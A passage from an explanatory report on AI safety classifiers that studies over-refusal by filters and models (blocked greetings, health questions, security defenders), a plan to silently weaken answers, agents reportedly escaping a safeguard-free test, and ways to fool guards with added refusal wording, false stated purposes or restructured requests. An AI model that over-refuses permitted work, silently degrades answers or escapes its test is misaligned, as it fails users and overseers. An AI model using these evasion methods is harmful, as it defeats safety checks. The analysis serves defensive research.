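The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-team testers whose work was not in the training data. Each change reduced successful attacks, and the two together worked best. Averaging over much more or much less than 16 tokens made the probe worse, as did using fewer layers. When the probe used every layer and its threshold flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe beat the small classifier and nearly matched the main one, but it flagged more harmless science questions. The researchers cut the exchanges to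 20,000 tokens, so this test doesn't show whether the probe would fail on very long prompts, as Google's early probes did.

Probes sometimes fall further behind separate guard models. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) compared ways of monitoring replies from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. With false alarms limited to 5%, a probe caught 71.8% of unsafe replies, while a guard model the same size as the Qwen model caught 84.7%. The probe used only three layers, which may partly explain why it caught fewer. It added less than 2% to the time per token, compared with about 86% for the guard model.

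Zibakhsh and colleagues also built a monitor that reuses most of the original model's computation. It caught 83.6% of unsafe replies and added 3.5% to the time. They labelled up to 128 points within each training reply instead of weighting the loss, and used another guard to find where the unsafe content began. They explain that a monitor trained only on finished replies may judge those well but still fail to catch unsafe content early.

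Training guards on labels for individual tokens in the reply may cause a different kind of overfitting. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark where the unsafe content began in 300 replies. Two guards trained with token labels tended to stop the replies before that point, and Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that the guards react to keywords. But the guards could also have been correctly predicting what came next, and *NExT-Guard* promotes a competing method that doesn't use token labels.

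### Why probes and classifiers make different mistakes

Combining two filters helps most when they miss different attacks. If each misses 10% of attacks and the misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same attacks, all 10% do.

Cunningham and colleagues ranked the red-team attacks by the score each filter gave them. The main classifier's ranking agreed less with the probe's than with the small classifier's. Averaging the main classifier's scores with the probe's also stopped more attacks than averaging them with the small classifier's. They chose the weights for each average on the same attacks they used to report results, which makes every combination look slightly better than it is. This probably matters little, since equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and main classifier.

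This may be because a separate classifier sees only the text, while a probe also picks up what the protected model is about to do. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) found evidence for this in 15 open models. Probes that read the hidden state just before the reply tended to follow each model's own decision to refuse, even among requests that other models refused equally often. The probes caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models' refusals caught 32% at the same false alarm rate.

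If Anthropic's probe works the same way, it has information that a separate classifier lacks, but anything that makes the model more willing to answer would also lower the probe's score, just when a second opinion is most useful. However, the study covered only prompts, and Anthropic's probe also reads replies. A simpler explanation is that the two classifiers make similar mistakes because both are language models trained in much the same way, and any other type of filter would differ from them. Cunningham and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

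### The final system

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the main classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The table compares the four systems.

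| | Separate checks | Exchange classifier | Two stages | Two stages with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (separate checks = 100) | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Serious vulnerabilities found | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Production traffic flagged (%) | 0.073 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.050 |

The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and nearly 30 times less than the separate checks. Anthropic's public summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the system adds about 1% to computation for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

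Anthropic also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, whose classifiers covered only chemical weapons and ran on different traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design flagged only 0.073%. The new system's rate is about a third lower than that, but higher than the rates for the two systems in between. Most of the drop from 0.38% must therefore have come from something other than the new design, perhaps better training data or a different mix of requests.

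Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, the lowest rate per query of the four systems. But a single discovery is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 28 per million queries, which includes the old system's 18.7. No method got all eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit their classifiers to a limited set of cases, and therefore recommend regular testing by people. It can also expose faults in the software around a classifier. In the 2025 programme, one tester's apparent success depended on a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply.

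### Refusal wording as a shortcut

A classifier that reads more text has more features to rely on. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), five guard models judged harmful requests with and without harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on requests and 8.4% of verdicts on replies. The original verdict had been correct in 72% of the changes for requests and in 64% of a hand-checked sample of the changes for replies. One passage was enough to cause most of the changes. The researchers did not find out why, but the passages had not changed how harmful the request or reply was.

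The cause is clearer when a classifier reads a reply containing a refusal. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, August 2026) examined WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training guard models. All 10,651 of its refusals to harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". In another dataset, GR-Train, all but 114 of 19,750 such refusals have that label.

This pattern probably comes from how developers collect replies. They often get the harmless ones from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and the harmful ones from models without safety training. A guard can then classify many of the training replies correctly by checking for a refusal. But a reply with refusal wording may also contain harmful instructions.

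Feng and colleagues tested guards on 282 harmful replies, with and without an added refusal sentence. They tried three refusal sentences and counted a verdict as changed if any of them turned it from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that were not refusals. The results, as a percentage of all the harmful replies, were:

| Guard | Training data | Changed by refusal wording | Changed by control sentences |
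|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72 | 0.71 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.71 | 4.98 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 15.96 | 5.67 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Not published | 18.09 | 4.61 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Not published | 6.38 | 4.26 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Not published | 8.87 | 4.96 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Not published | 6.03 | 3.90 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57 | 5.28 |
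| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Based on Aegis2 | 4.93 | 3.55 |

WildGuard recognised only 67% of these replies as harmful before the refusal wording was added, and the wording reversed more than half of those correct verdicts. The more completely the added wording expressed a refusal, the more verdicts changed, from none for a fragment that refused nothing to 37.72% for a full apology and refusal. This suggests that the guard responds to the meaning of a refusal as well as to particular words. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

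The two guards least affected by refusal wording were trained on Aegis2 or data based on it. Its developers added 5,200 synthetic safe replies, many of which explained the harm, offered other help or moved the conversation to a safer topic. A guard can't identify these replies as harmless by checking for a refusal, so it has to learn other signs that a reply is safe. Kim and Kim saw a similar benefit when they trained models on varied explanations instead of a stock refusal.

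The comparison isn't controlled, because the guards also differ in their underlying models and the rest of their training data. A stronger test, which Feng and colleagues didn't run, would be to train the same guard with and without the varied replies. They also didn't try adding harmful replies that contain refusal wording, labelled as harmful, which developers could use to teach a guard directly that such wording doesn't make a reply safe.

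Switching off the parts of each guard most responsible for the shortcut reduced it without retraining. Across seven guards, the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, while overall accuracy, measured by F1, barely changed. The repaired guards also flagged 76.7% of the harmful replies that had no added wording, up from 71.6%. Since F1 stayed about the same, they must also have raised more false alarms, so some of the improvement may come from flagging more replies overall.

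All of these tests used public benchmarks, and none covered Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic's 2025 training process used a language model to remove accidental refusals from the synthetic data, and Cunningham and colleagues say they followed it. With few refusals in the data, their classifiers would have been less likely to learn that a refusal means a harmless reply. But they would also have had few examples of harmful replies that contain a refusal, so only a direct test could show whether they have the same weakness.

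## Claude Fable 5: a filter set too broad and then retrained

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights, went to the general public with classifiers meant to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at *distillation*, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which is called a *fallback*.

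Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, as its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirmed two months later. The company had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough for a model that could carry out real scientific tasks.

The classifiers extend the exchange-classifier research and are AI systems separate from the answering model. They are still relevant to filters inside a model, because Anthropic trained them on examples that follow a set of written rules, and any filter trained that way can make the same two errors and learn the same shortcuts. Their errors are also easier to trace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that the model itself very rarely refused harmless requests in Anthropic's general safety tests, so when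 Fable 5 withholds a harmless answer about cell division, the classifier is almost certainly responsible.

### What a fallback changes

A fallback makes a false refusal cheaper, which affects where the threshold should be. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, L the harm that withholding prevents if it is, and c the cost of withholding if it isn't. Withholding is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, or

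p > c / (c + L)

As an invented example, suppose L is 1,000 and a harmless user loses 10 from a flat refusal. The filter should then withhold whenever p is above about 1%. If a decent answer from a weaker model reduces that loss to 1, the threshold drops to about 0.1%, and the filter should flag far more requests. But a fallback also lowers L, because a malicious user still gets the weaker model's help, and the filter prevents only the extra harm that Fable 5 could add.

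The value of c also varies between people. Someone asking about a symptom may hardly notice the difference between the two models, while a researcher who chose Fable 5 for a problem that Opus 4.8 couldn't solve is left without a solution. Developers who use the API don't get a fallback model by default. The system blocks the request and returns a reason, and they have to set up the fallback themselves.

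### "Hello" and other false refusals

The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, who reported that the classifier switched him to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In one of those sessions, he had typed only "hello". The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* adds that the session had no code, files or tool calls.

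No rule about biology could justify flagging a greeting, so something else in the model's input probably triggered the classifier. Anthropic now explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* that its checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, and that text the user never typed can trigger a block. Famulare's problem was tied to his account, so saved information about his work may have been enough. If so, the filter used context but counted his legitimate profession against him.

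Ordinary questions triggered the filter for other users. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that basic questions about cancer caused a switch to the weaker model. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, "What is protein?" also caused a switch the day after launch.

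Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*, measured the problem during the first four days. They took 500 questions that people had typed into search engines and asked Fable 5 each one once. It passed 243 (48.6%) to Opus 4.8. The rate was 88.9% for questions about cancer, 79.3% for reproductive health and 68.0% for infectious disease. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, answered 218 of the 243.

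Fable 5 fell back on 95% of the questions containing "survive" and 90% of those containing "cancer". Adiniaev and colleagues conclude that the filter responded to disease vocabulary and the framing of the question instead of unsafe intent. These rates alone don't show that the filter learned a shortcut, because Anthropic had meant to block nearly all biology, and a classifier that flagged every mention of cancer might have been working as intended. The difference between question types is stronger evidence, because Fable 5 fell back on 63.1% of questions about prognosis and on none about treatment, although treatment is just as biological. The researchers took the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, which groups questions that open with the same words, so the overall rate may not hold for the rest of the collection.

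A smaller test by seconds0 used 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology, which is much closer to what Anthropic was worried about. With so few questions, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, but it is consistent with the lower rate for infectious disease than for cancer. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

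### How an average hides the people it fails

At launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is consistent with everything Famulare reported.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users with ten sessions each, 40 users work in biology, and the filter flags all 400 of their sessions. It also flags 0.5% of the other 9,600 sessions, or 48, for a total of 448 out of 10,000, about 4.5%. Most users never see a fallback, but those who work in biology get one in every session. The overall percentage of flagged sessions doesn't show this concentration, but the share of users who lose most of their sessions would.

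The average also depends on who keeps using the model. If biologists give up on it, the rate falls without any improvement in the filter. The rate also includes both correct and false flags, so it isn't a false refusal rate.

Outside testers got very different results depending on what they asked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports figures from two model-testing companies, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI. The table lists these figures alongside the others.

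| What the model was asked | Blocked or passed to Opus 4.8 (%) |
|---|---|
| Exam questions on maths, philosophy and econometrics (seconds0) | 0 |
| All user sessions (Anthropic) | under 5 |
| Ten tests of economically useful tasks (Artificial Analysis) | about 8 |
| Exam questions in eight subjects (seconds0) | 36 |
| Consumer health questions (Adiniaev and colleagues) | 48.6 |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions (Vals AI) | nearly 100 |

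Most of the fallbacks that Artificial Analysis recorded were on science questions, so even its 8% was concentrated in one part of the test.

### Withholding without telling the user

A separate dispute concerned requests for help with building advanced language models. Anthropic worried that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who had weaker safeguards. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original system card's passage on these requests. According to the passage, Fable 5 would keep answering them, but less well and without the user being told, rather than fall back.

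The system card listed three possible ways of doing this: altering the prompt before the model read it, pushing the model's hidden states in a chosen direction, or using a small set of specially trained extra weights. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. As with the 5%, the small overall figure makes this concentration easy to miss. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have got a weakened answer. AI developers probably send much more than average, which would lower that share, but it could still be a large part of their work.

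After an angry reaction, Anthropic apologised late the next day and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology requests did. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, which let the company ship quickly with very few false positives.

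This argument has some merit, because an attacker can learn from a notice whether the latest rewording worked, and attackers who get feedback are much harder to stop. But the same secrecy makes the claim about false positives hard to check. Famulare could complain because he saw that the model had changed, and Adiniaev and colleagues could count fallbacks because the fallbacks were visible. An engineer who gets a deliberately poor answer about training software has no reason to report an error. They may conclude that their own idea was bad, or spend days on a suggestion that the full model would never have made. Engineers whom the filter never affected can't be sure of that, so they have to doubt every disappointing answer too.

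When a model silently weakens its answers, researchers can't separate its ability from the effect of the safeguard. Fable 5's refusals were visible, so Vals AI could publish two sets of scores, one that included the answers from Opus 4.8 and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Silent weakening would have produced only a single score.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on open models, made about the same distinction in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He found the visible filters frustrating but thought Anthropic was within its rights to use them. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI". He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier for this subject too. Anthropic then switched to one, which Lambert said did not fully restore trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the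 restriction altogether.

Fallbacks also vary in how visible they are to users. Anthropic had promised to inform users of every fallback in biology, yet Famulare described his switch in Claude Code as silent. For some interfaces, Anthropic commits in the system card only to having the software emit an event when a fallback occurs, and a program can log that event without anyone reading it.

### The August revision

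Anthropic put a retrained biology classifier into its own products on 6 August and announced it the next day. The company had first rewritten the classifier's constitution, or list of rules, to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment on the changes. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content.

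In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Anthropic expected the largest difference in biology education and on everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means. It also expected clinicians to get more help.

The classifier still blocked dual-use work, including virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic accepted that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. These requests now went to Opus 5 instead of the older Opus 4.8, so the people affected lost somewhat less than in June. The classifier also kept a *safety margin*, meaning it still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless in case it has misjudged them.

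An 85% drop could come from a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, from rules that permit more, or from both. Anthropic claims both, but the figure doesn't show how much each contributed or how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 biology requests, ten of them harmful, and the new one flags 150. Those 150 could include all ten harmful requests or only five, and the reduction would be 85% either way.

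Retraining may have made the filter miss more harmful requests. When Xue and colleagues trained a model on harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones, false refusals fell steeply, but the model also answered more harmful requests. Anthropic's detailed exceptions are a similar remedy, though for a different type of filter. The phrase "generally trigger" is compatible with a small rise in missed harm, and the announcement gives no rate for before or after the retraining.

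Outsiders can give the revised system the same 500 health questions and count the fallbacks. To measure missed harm, they would need a set of truly dangerous questions, experts who can judge the answers, and permission to run the test. They would also need to have run the same questions on the June classifier to know what had changed.

### Whether it was right to start broad

Anthropic's argument starts from the premise that wrongly answering a request can do more harm than wrongly refusing one. It judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that they could not find elsewhere, and that in biology this could be catastrophic. By contrast, a better classifier can correct false refusals two months later.

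It also argues that a precise line is hard to draw. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on the toxic parts of snake venom. Capable attackers can therefore present dangerous work as ordinary research. The company was also unsure how dangerous the model was. The system card concludes that Mythos 5 falls short of Anthropic's threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons, but adds that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, two of three teams of general biologists using the model outperformed all three teams that included specialists.

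Anthropic said the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the filter. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, told Fortune (2026) around the launch that Anthropic knew the filter would block some harmless requests at first.

Silicon Canals complained that a model sold as the best available for scientific research could not explain what a prion is without causing a downgrade. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

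Anthropic's choice to release Fable 5 in June was better than delaying it. Biologists would not have had the model in June either way, and everyone else got it about two months earlier than if the company had waited for the August classifier. The criticism is stronger if the alternative is a somewhat narrower filter on the day of release, but it is hard to judge from outside whether Anthropic could have built one in time. "What is protein?" got a normal answer within about a day of being flagged, which suggests that some of the worst errors were quick to fix, although the classifier may also have given different results on different attempts.

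Another objection is that a strict filter achieves little if people can get the same answer elsewhere. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) gives an example involving Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model with its own safeguards. In September, Opus 5.5 refused a question about how a plant-derived detergent helps to isolate microbes in clinical samples. Several models with freely downloadable weights answered it, and the molecular biologist who wrote the question graded two of those answers at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Opus 5. The refusal therefore didn't prevent people from getting an answer to this question. But this is one question with one grader, and Anthropic's case for Fable 5's filter rests on tasks where it believes no other public source would be as useful.

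### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic has kept the same basic arrangement through two more versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, says that the model has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, presumably in their revised form. The cybersecurity filter changed more, with a wider safety margin because the new model was better at attacks. Anthropic still reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It also began letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities.

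Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes verification programmes through which organisations doing beneficial biomedical or security work can apply for Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, citing the system card, that the two models still differ only in their safeguards, mainly those for biology and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model has not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but doubts that Anthropic's tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

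The card also gives a rough idea of how much a fallback matters. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. The wider the gap between the main model and its substitute, the more harm a correct fallback prevents and the more help a legitimate biologist loses to a mistaken one.

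Flagged biology requests still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic still advises against using Fable models for professional biology research. Requests about building advanced language models now go to Opus 5 as well. In the company's apps, after any flag, even a false one, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back can trigger the filter again if the original request is still in the conversation.

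Anthropic says that, as of September, biology had one of the lowest false positive rates of any category, though it gives no numbers. It now charges for biology requests that the classifier blocks before any answer appears, to make coordinated attacks on the filter more expensive. A biologist whose harmless question is flagged this way therefore pays once for the refusal and again for the answer from Opus.

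## Stated purposes: defenders refused and requests reframed

Context matters more in computer security than in almost any other field, because attackers and defenders ask about the same things. It is also harder to check, because the only evidence of a person's purpose available to a filter is usually what that person says.

### An investigation that safeguards blocked

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that AI agents carried out from start to finish, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. The company used its own AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, trace the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

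Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they included large amounts of real attack commands and code. The logs contained plenty of evidence of an attack but did not prove whether the user was attacking or defending. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. With AI, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

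Fortune (2026) reported two weeks later that the models that "refused a large part of that work" were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The intruder turned out to be a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, the models had broken out of a test for which OpenAI had deliberately removed the safeguards.

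Talos retold the story in August as an example of the "safety penalty", its term for the time defenders lose when safeguards meant for the general public block legitimate security work. Talos says changing models delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face doesn't mention in its disclosure how long the change took, and says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Talos also argues that attackers avoid this penalty because they can pick an open model that doesn't refuse them, and that these models have nearly caught up in reasoning. If open models are good enough that blocking attackers elsewhere achieves little, they are also good enough for defenders, who lose only the time it takes to switch. But switching was unusually easy for Hugging Face, whose business is working with open models, and most security teams lack the hardware and expertise to run them.

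Talos recommends that teams measure how often their models refuse. It also suggests a gateway that automatically sends refused requests to a less restricted model under the team's control. This is the reverse of Fable 5's fallback to a less capable model.

### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measures how common these refusals are, using 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt was legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake.

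The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These figures include vague answers and advice to consult a professional as well as flat refusals. The table shows how the rate varied with what the students wrote.

| Feature of the prompt | Refused with it (%) | Refused without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming words, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5 | 11.2 |
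| A claim of authorisation, such as being on the defending team | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| A claim of authorisation, in prompts with alarming words | 50.0 | 28.7 |

The 50% in the last row is the most striking figure but also the least reliable, because the sample is so small. The published rates imply that about 118 prompts contained alarming words, and only about ten of those also claimed authorisation. The difference between five refusals out of ten with that claim and 31 out of 108 without it could easily be due to chance.

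By the same arithmetic, about seven in eight refused prompts contained none of the listed alarming words. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. One used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a whole prompt, and rated a random refused prompt as more likely to be refused than a random answered one 83% of the time. Another, which used only whether a prompt contained alarming words or a claim of authorisation, did so 57% of the time.

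They conclude that the models respond to how close a request's meaning is to harmful content, rather than to keywords. Part of the gap between the classifiers is unavoidable, since a feature that appears in 5% of prompts can't help rank the other 95%. But the conclusion fits the experiment by Xue and colleagues in which a model refused paraphrases of its training requests almost as often as the originals.

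Refusals were most common for some of the most useful defensive work. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them) and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. They refused no requests for log analysis, although safeguards on newer models prevented Hugging Face from using them for that job. The students' log questions shared little vocabulary with attacks, whereas Hugging Face's logs were full of attack code.

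The finding about authorisation matters most here because it suggests that explaining a legitimate purpose can backfire. The rates in the table can't establish this, because people may be more likely to explain themselves when they know a request sounds bad. In that case, the request itself, not the explanation, would cause the refusal.

Campbell and colleagues therefore rewrote prompts to remove the claim of authorisation, which cut refusals on the same tasks from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but the drop amounts to roughly ten prompts. They also describe rewriting prompts that a model had already refused, and some of those might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The study gives some reason to think that claiming authorisation increases refusals, and no evidence that it reduces them.

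This could be a bigger problem for AI agents than for people. A student can reword a refused question, but an agent repairing a system may fail at that step. Developers also tend to tell a security agent in its system prompt that it has permission to analyse threats, the kind of statement that seemed to make refusals more likely. Campbell and colleagues raise this concern but did not test agents.

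Their data has no prompts from attackers, so it measures only false refusals. Judging whether a model should believe a claim of authorisation also requires knowing how often attackers make such claims.

### What a stated purpose is worth

A stated purpose is evidence of good intent only if legitimate users state it more often than malicious ones do. Bayes' rule gives its exact value:

odds after = odds before × m / g

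The odds of malice are the number of malicious users divided by the number of legitimate ones. m is the fraction of malicious users who state a good purpose, and g is the fraction of legitimate users who do. Stating a good purpose makes malice less likely if m is smaller than g and more likely if m is larger. If the two are equal, it doesn't change the odds.

Suppose 100,000 people make the same dual-use request, and 1,000 of them (1%) are malicious. Of the 99,000 legitimate users, 60% mention a good purpose, such as protecting their employer's network. Only 20% of the malicious users do. That means 59,400 legitimate users and 200 malicious ones state a good purpose, so about 0.3% of the people who state one are malicious.

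Now suppose that all malicious users discover that the statement works and start making it. The same 59,400 legitimate users are then mixed with 1,000 malicious ones. The table also includes a verified credential, such as proof of employment, which 60% of legitimate users and 0.5% of malicious users can show.

| Evidence | Legitimate users who have it (%) | Malicious users who have it (%) | Malicious share among those who have it (%) |
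|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 |
| Stated purpose, before malicious users adapt | 60 | 20 | 0.34 |
| Stated purpose, after they adapt | 60 | 100 | 1.66 |
| Checked credential | 60 | 0.5 | 0.008 |

A filter that answers everyone who states a good purpose works reasonably well at first, serving 59,400 legitimate users and letting 200 malicious ones through. After malicious users adapt, it lets all 1,000 of them through and serves no more legitimate users than before. Reframing works against filters that trust context because malicious users can request the same information and just add a sentence stating a good purpose.

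If the filter learned its rule from requests collected before anyone adapted to it, the stated purpose is a shortcut like the positions of the stars and moons, but here people have a reason to break the pattern.

A filter that ignores stated purposes assigns every request the same 1% chance of malice. With a threshold of 0.5%, it refuses all 99,000 legitimate users, including every defender who explained what they were doing, while a threshold of 2% lets it answer all 1,000 malicious users. No threshold in between can separate the two groups, because the filter doesn't use the context that distinguishes them.

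With a threshold of 0.5%, a well-calibrated filter would answer people who state a purpose until malicious users learn to lie about theirs, and would then refuse them all. The 59,400 honest users would be refused even though their behavior hadn't changed. Attackers who lie about their purpose therefore do harm even when the filter refuses them, because they make it less useful for honest users to state their real purpose.

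The formula also suggests a more charitable explanation for the refusals that Campbell and colleagues found. Only about 5% of the students' prompts claimed authorisation. If that rate were typical of legitimate users, and 20% of attackers made the claim, m/g would be 4 and the claim would raise the chance of malice from 1% to almost 4%. A model could therefore be right, on average, to become more suspicious of users who claim authorisation, even though every student in the competition was legitimate.

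But the ratio that matters is the one among a model's actual users, which may be very different from the one in its training data. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of authorisation with attackers, who often invent them. Safety training deliberately includes many attacks but may include few real defenders who mention their job. A model trained on such data would overestimate how often these claims are false. Nobody has shown that this happened with these three models, whose training data is not public.

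Tone is even weaker evidence than a stated purpose, because a user can change it without lying. OpenAI's o3 answered a neutral wording and refused a more suggestive one, so its decision depended on a difference that any user could remove.

### The same request in another form

Someone can also change the form of a request without changing its purpose or meaning. This should be easier for a filter to handle than a new purpose, which may justify a different decision, because a change of form alone never does.

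In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) set the standard that a model that responds safely to a request in one form should respond safely to it in every equivalent form. They tested models from 2024 and earlier with harmful requests rearranged without changing their meaning. Attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time when the request came in one message and 24.1% when it came over several. With images, the rates were 16.4% for one image and 28.4% for several.

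These rates count any engagement with the harmful request in any of the repeated runs, so they include some weak answers. Some differences within models are also larger than the averages show. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several messages and 8.3% only in a single one. Gemini 1.5 Flash was slightly more vulnerable to one image than to several, at 47.3% and 42.3%. A developer who tests a model against one form of attack therefore can't assume that the result holds for another, or predict which form will work more often.

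Unusual formats also caused false refusals. Broomfield and colleagues put 90 harmless requests into two of the image formats they had used for attacks, and Claude Sonnet refused 69.44% of the resulting prompts. About a quarter of the harmful requests in one of those formats still succeeded. The model evidently treated the format as a sign of danger but did not reliably recognise harmful requests. Broomfield and colleagues suggest that such formats may be more common in safety training than in pretraining, so the model would mostly have seen them alongside refusals.

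Under their remedy, the model first restates the request in plain English, and the system checks whether it would refuse that version. If so, the user gets the refusal. Otherwise, the model answers the original request. In tests on GPT-4o with two of the most successful types of attack, this cut the success rate from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used alternative from Nvidia, did about as well against the attacks but refused 42% of the harmless requests.

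The results agree with Bin Safi's finding that models refuse disguised requests more often after restating them. Restating a request can remove an odd format, but an accurate restatement will keep a false purpose because the purpose is part of the request's meaning.

### Checked credentials

A credential is useful because the requester can't create it by typing a sentence. In the invented example, it reduces the malicious share by a factor of about 120, from 1% to less than 0.01%. If the filter were designed only to limit the average harm per answer, it could give people with credentials help about 120 times as dangerous as what it gives everyone else.

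Anthropic has begun to use credentials in this way. It says its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. The company had promised "trusted access pathways" when it revised Fable 5's biology filter in August. Organisations that do security work can also apply for verified access to Mythos 5.2.

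Any such programme causes delay, because checking who someone is and what they do takes time. A company with an intruder in its systems needs help within hours, so verification helps in an emergency only if the company applied beforehand. Hugging Face similarly advises having an open model vetted and ready before an incident.

Applicants also lose some privacy, because they have to tell the developer who they are and probably something about their work. This may be awkward for a security team with confidential clients. A verified account with a hosted model would have solved the refusals for Hugging Face, but the company would still have had to send out the attacker's data and the credentials in it. Hugging Face saw keeping this data on its own systems as a benefit of GLM-5.2.

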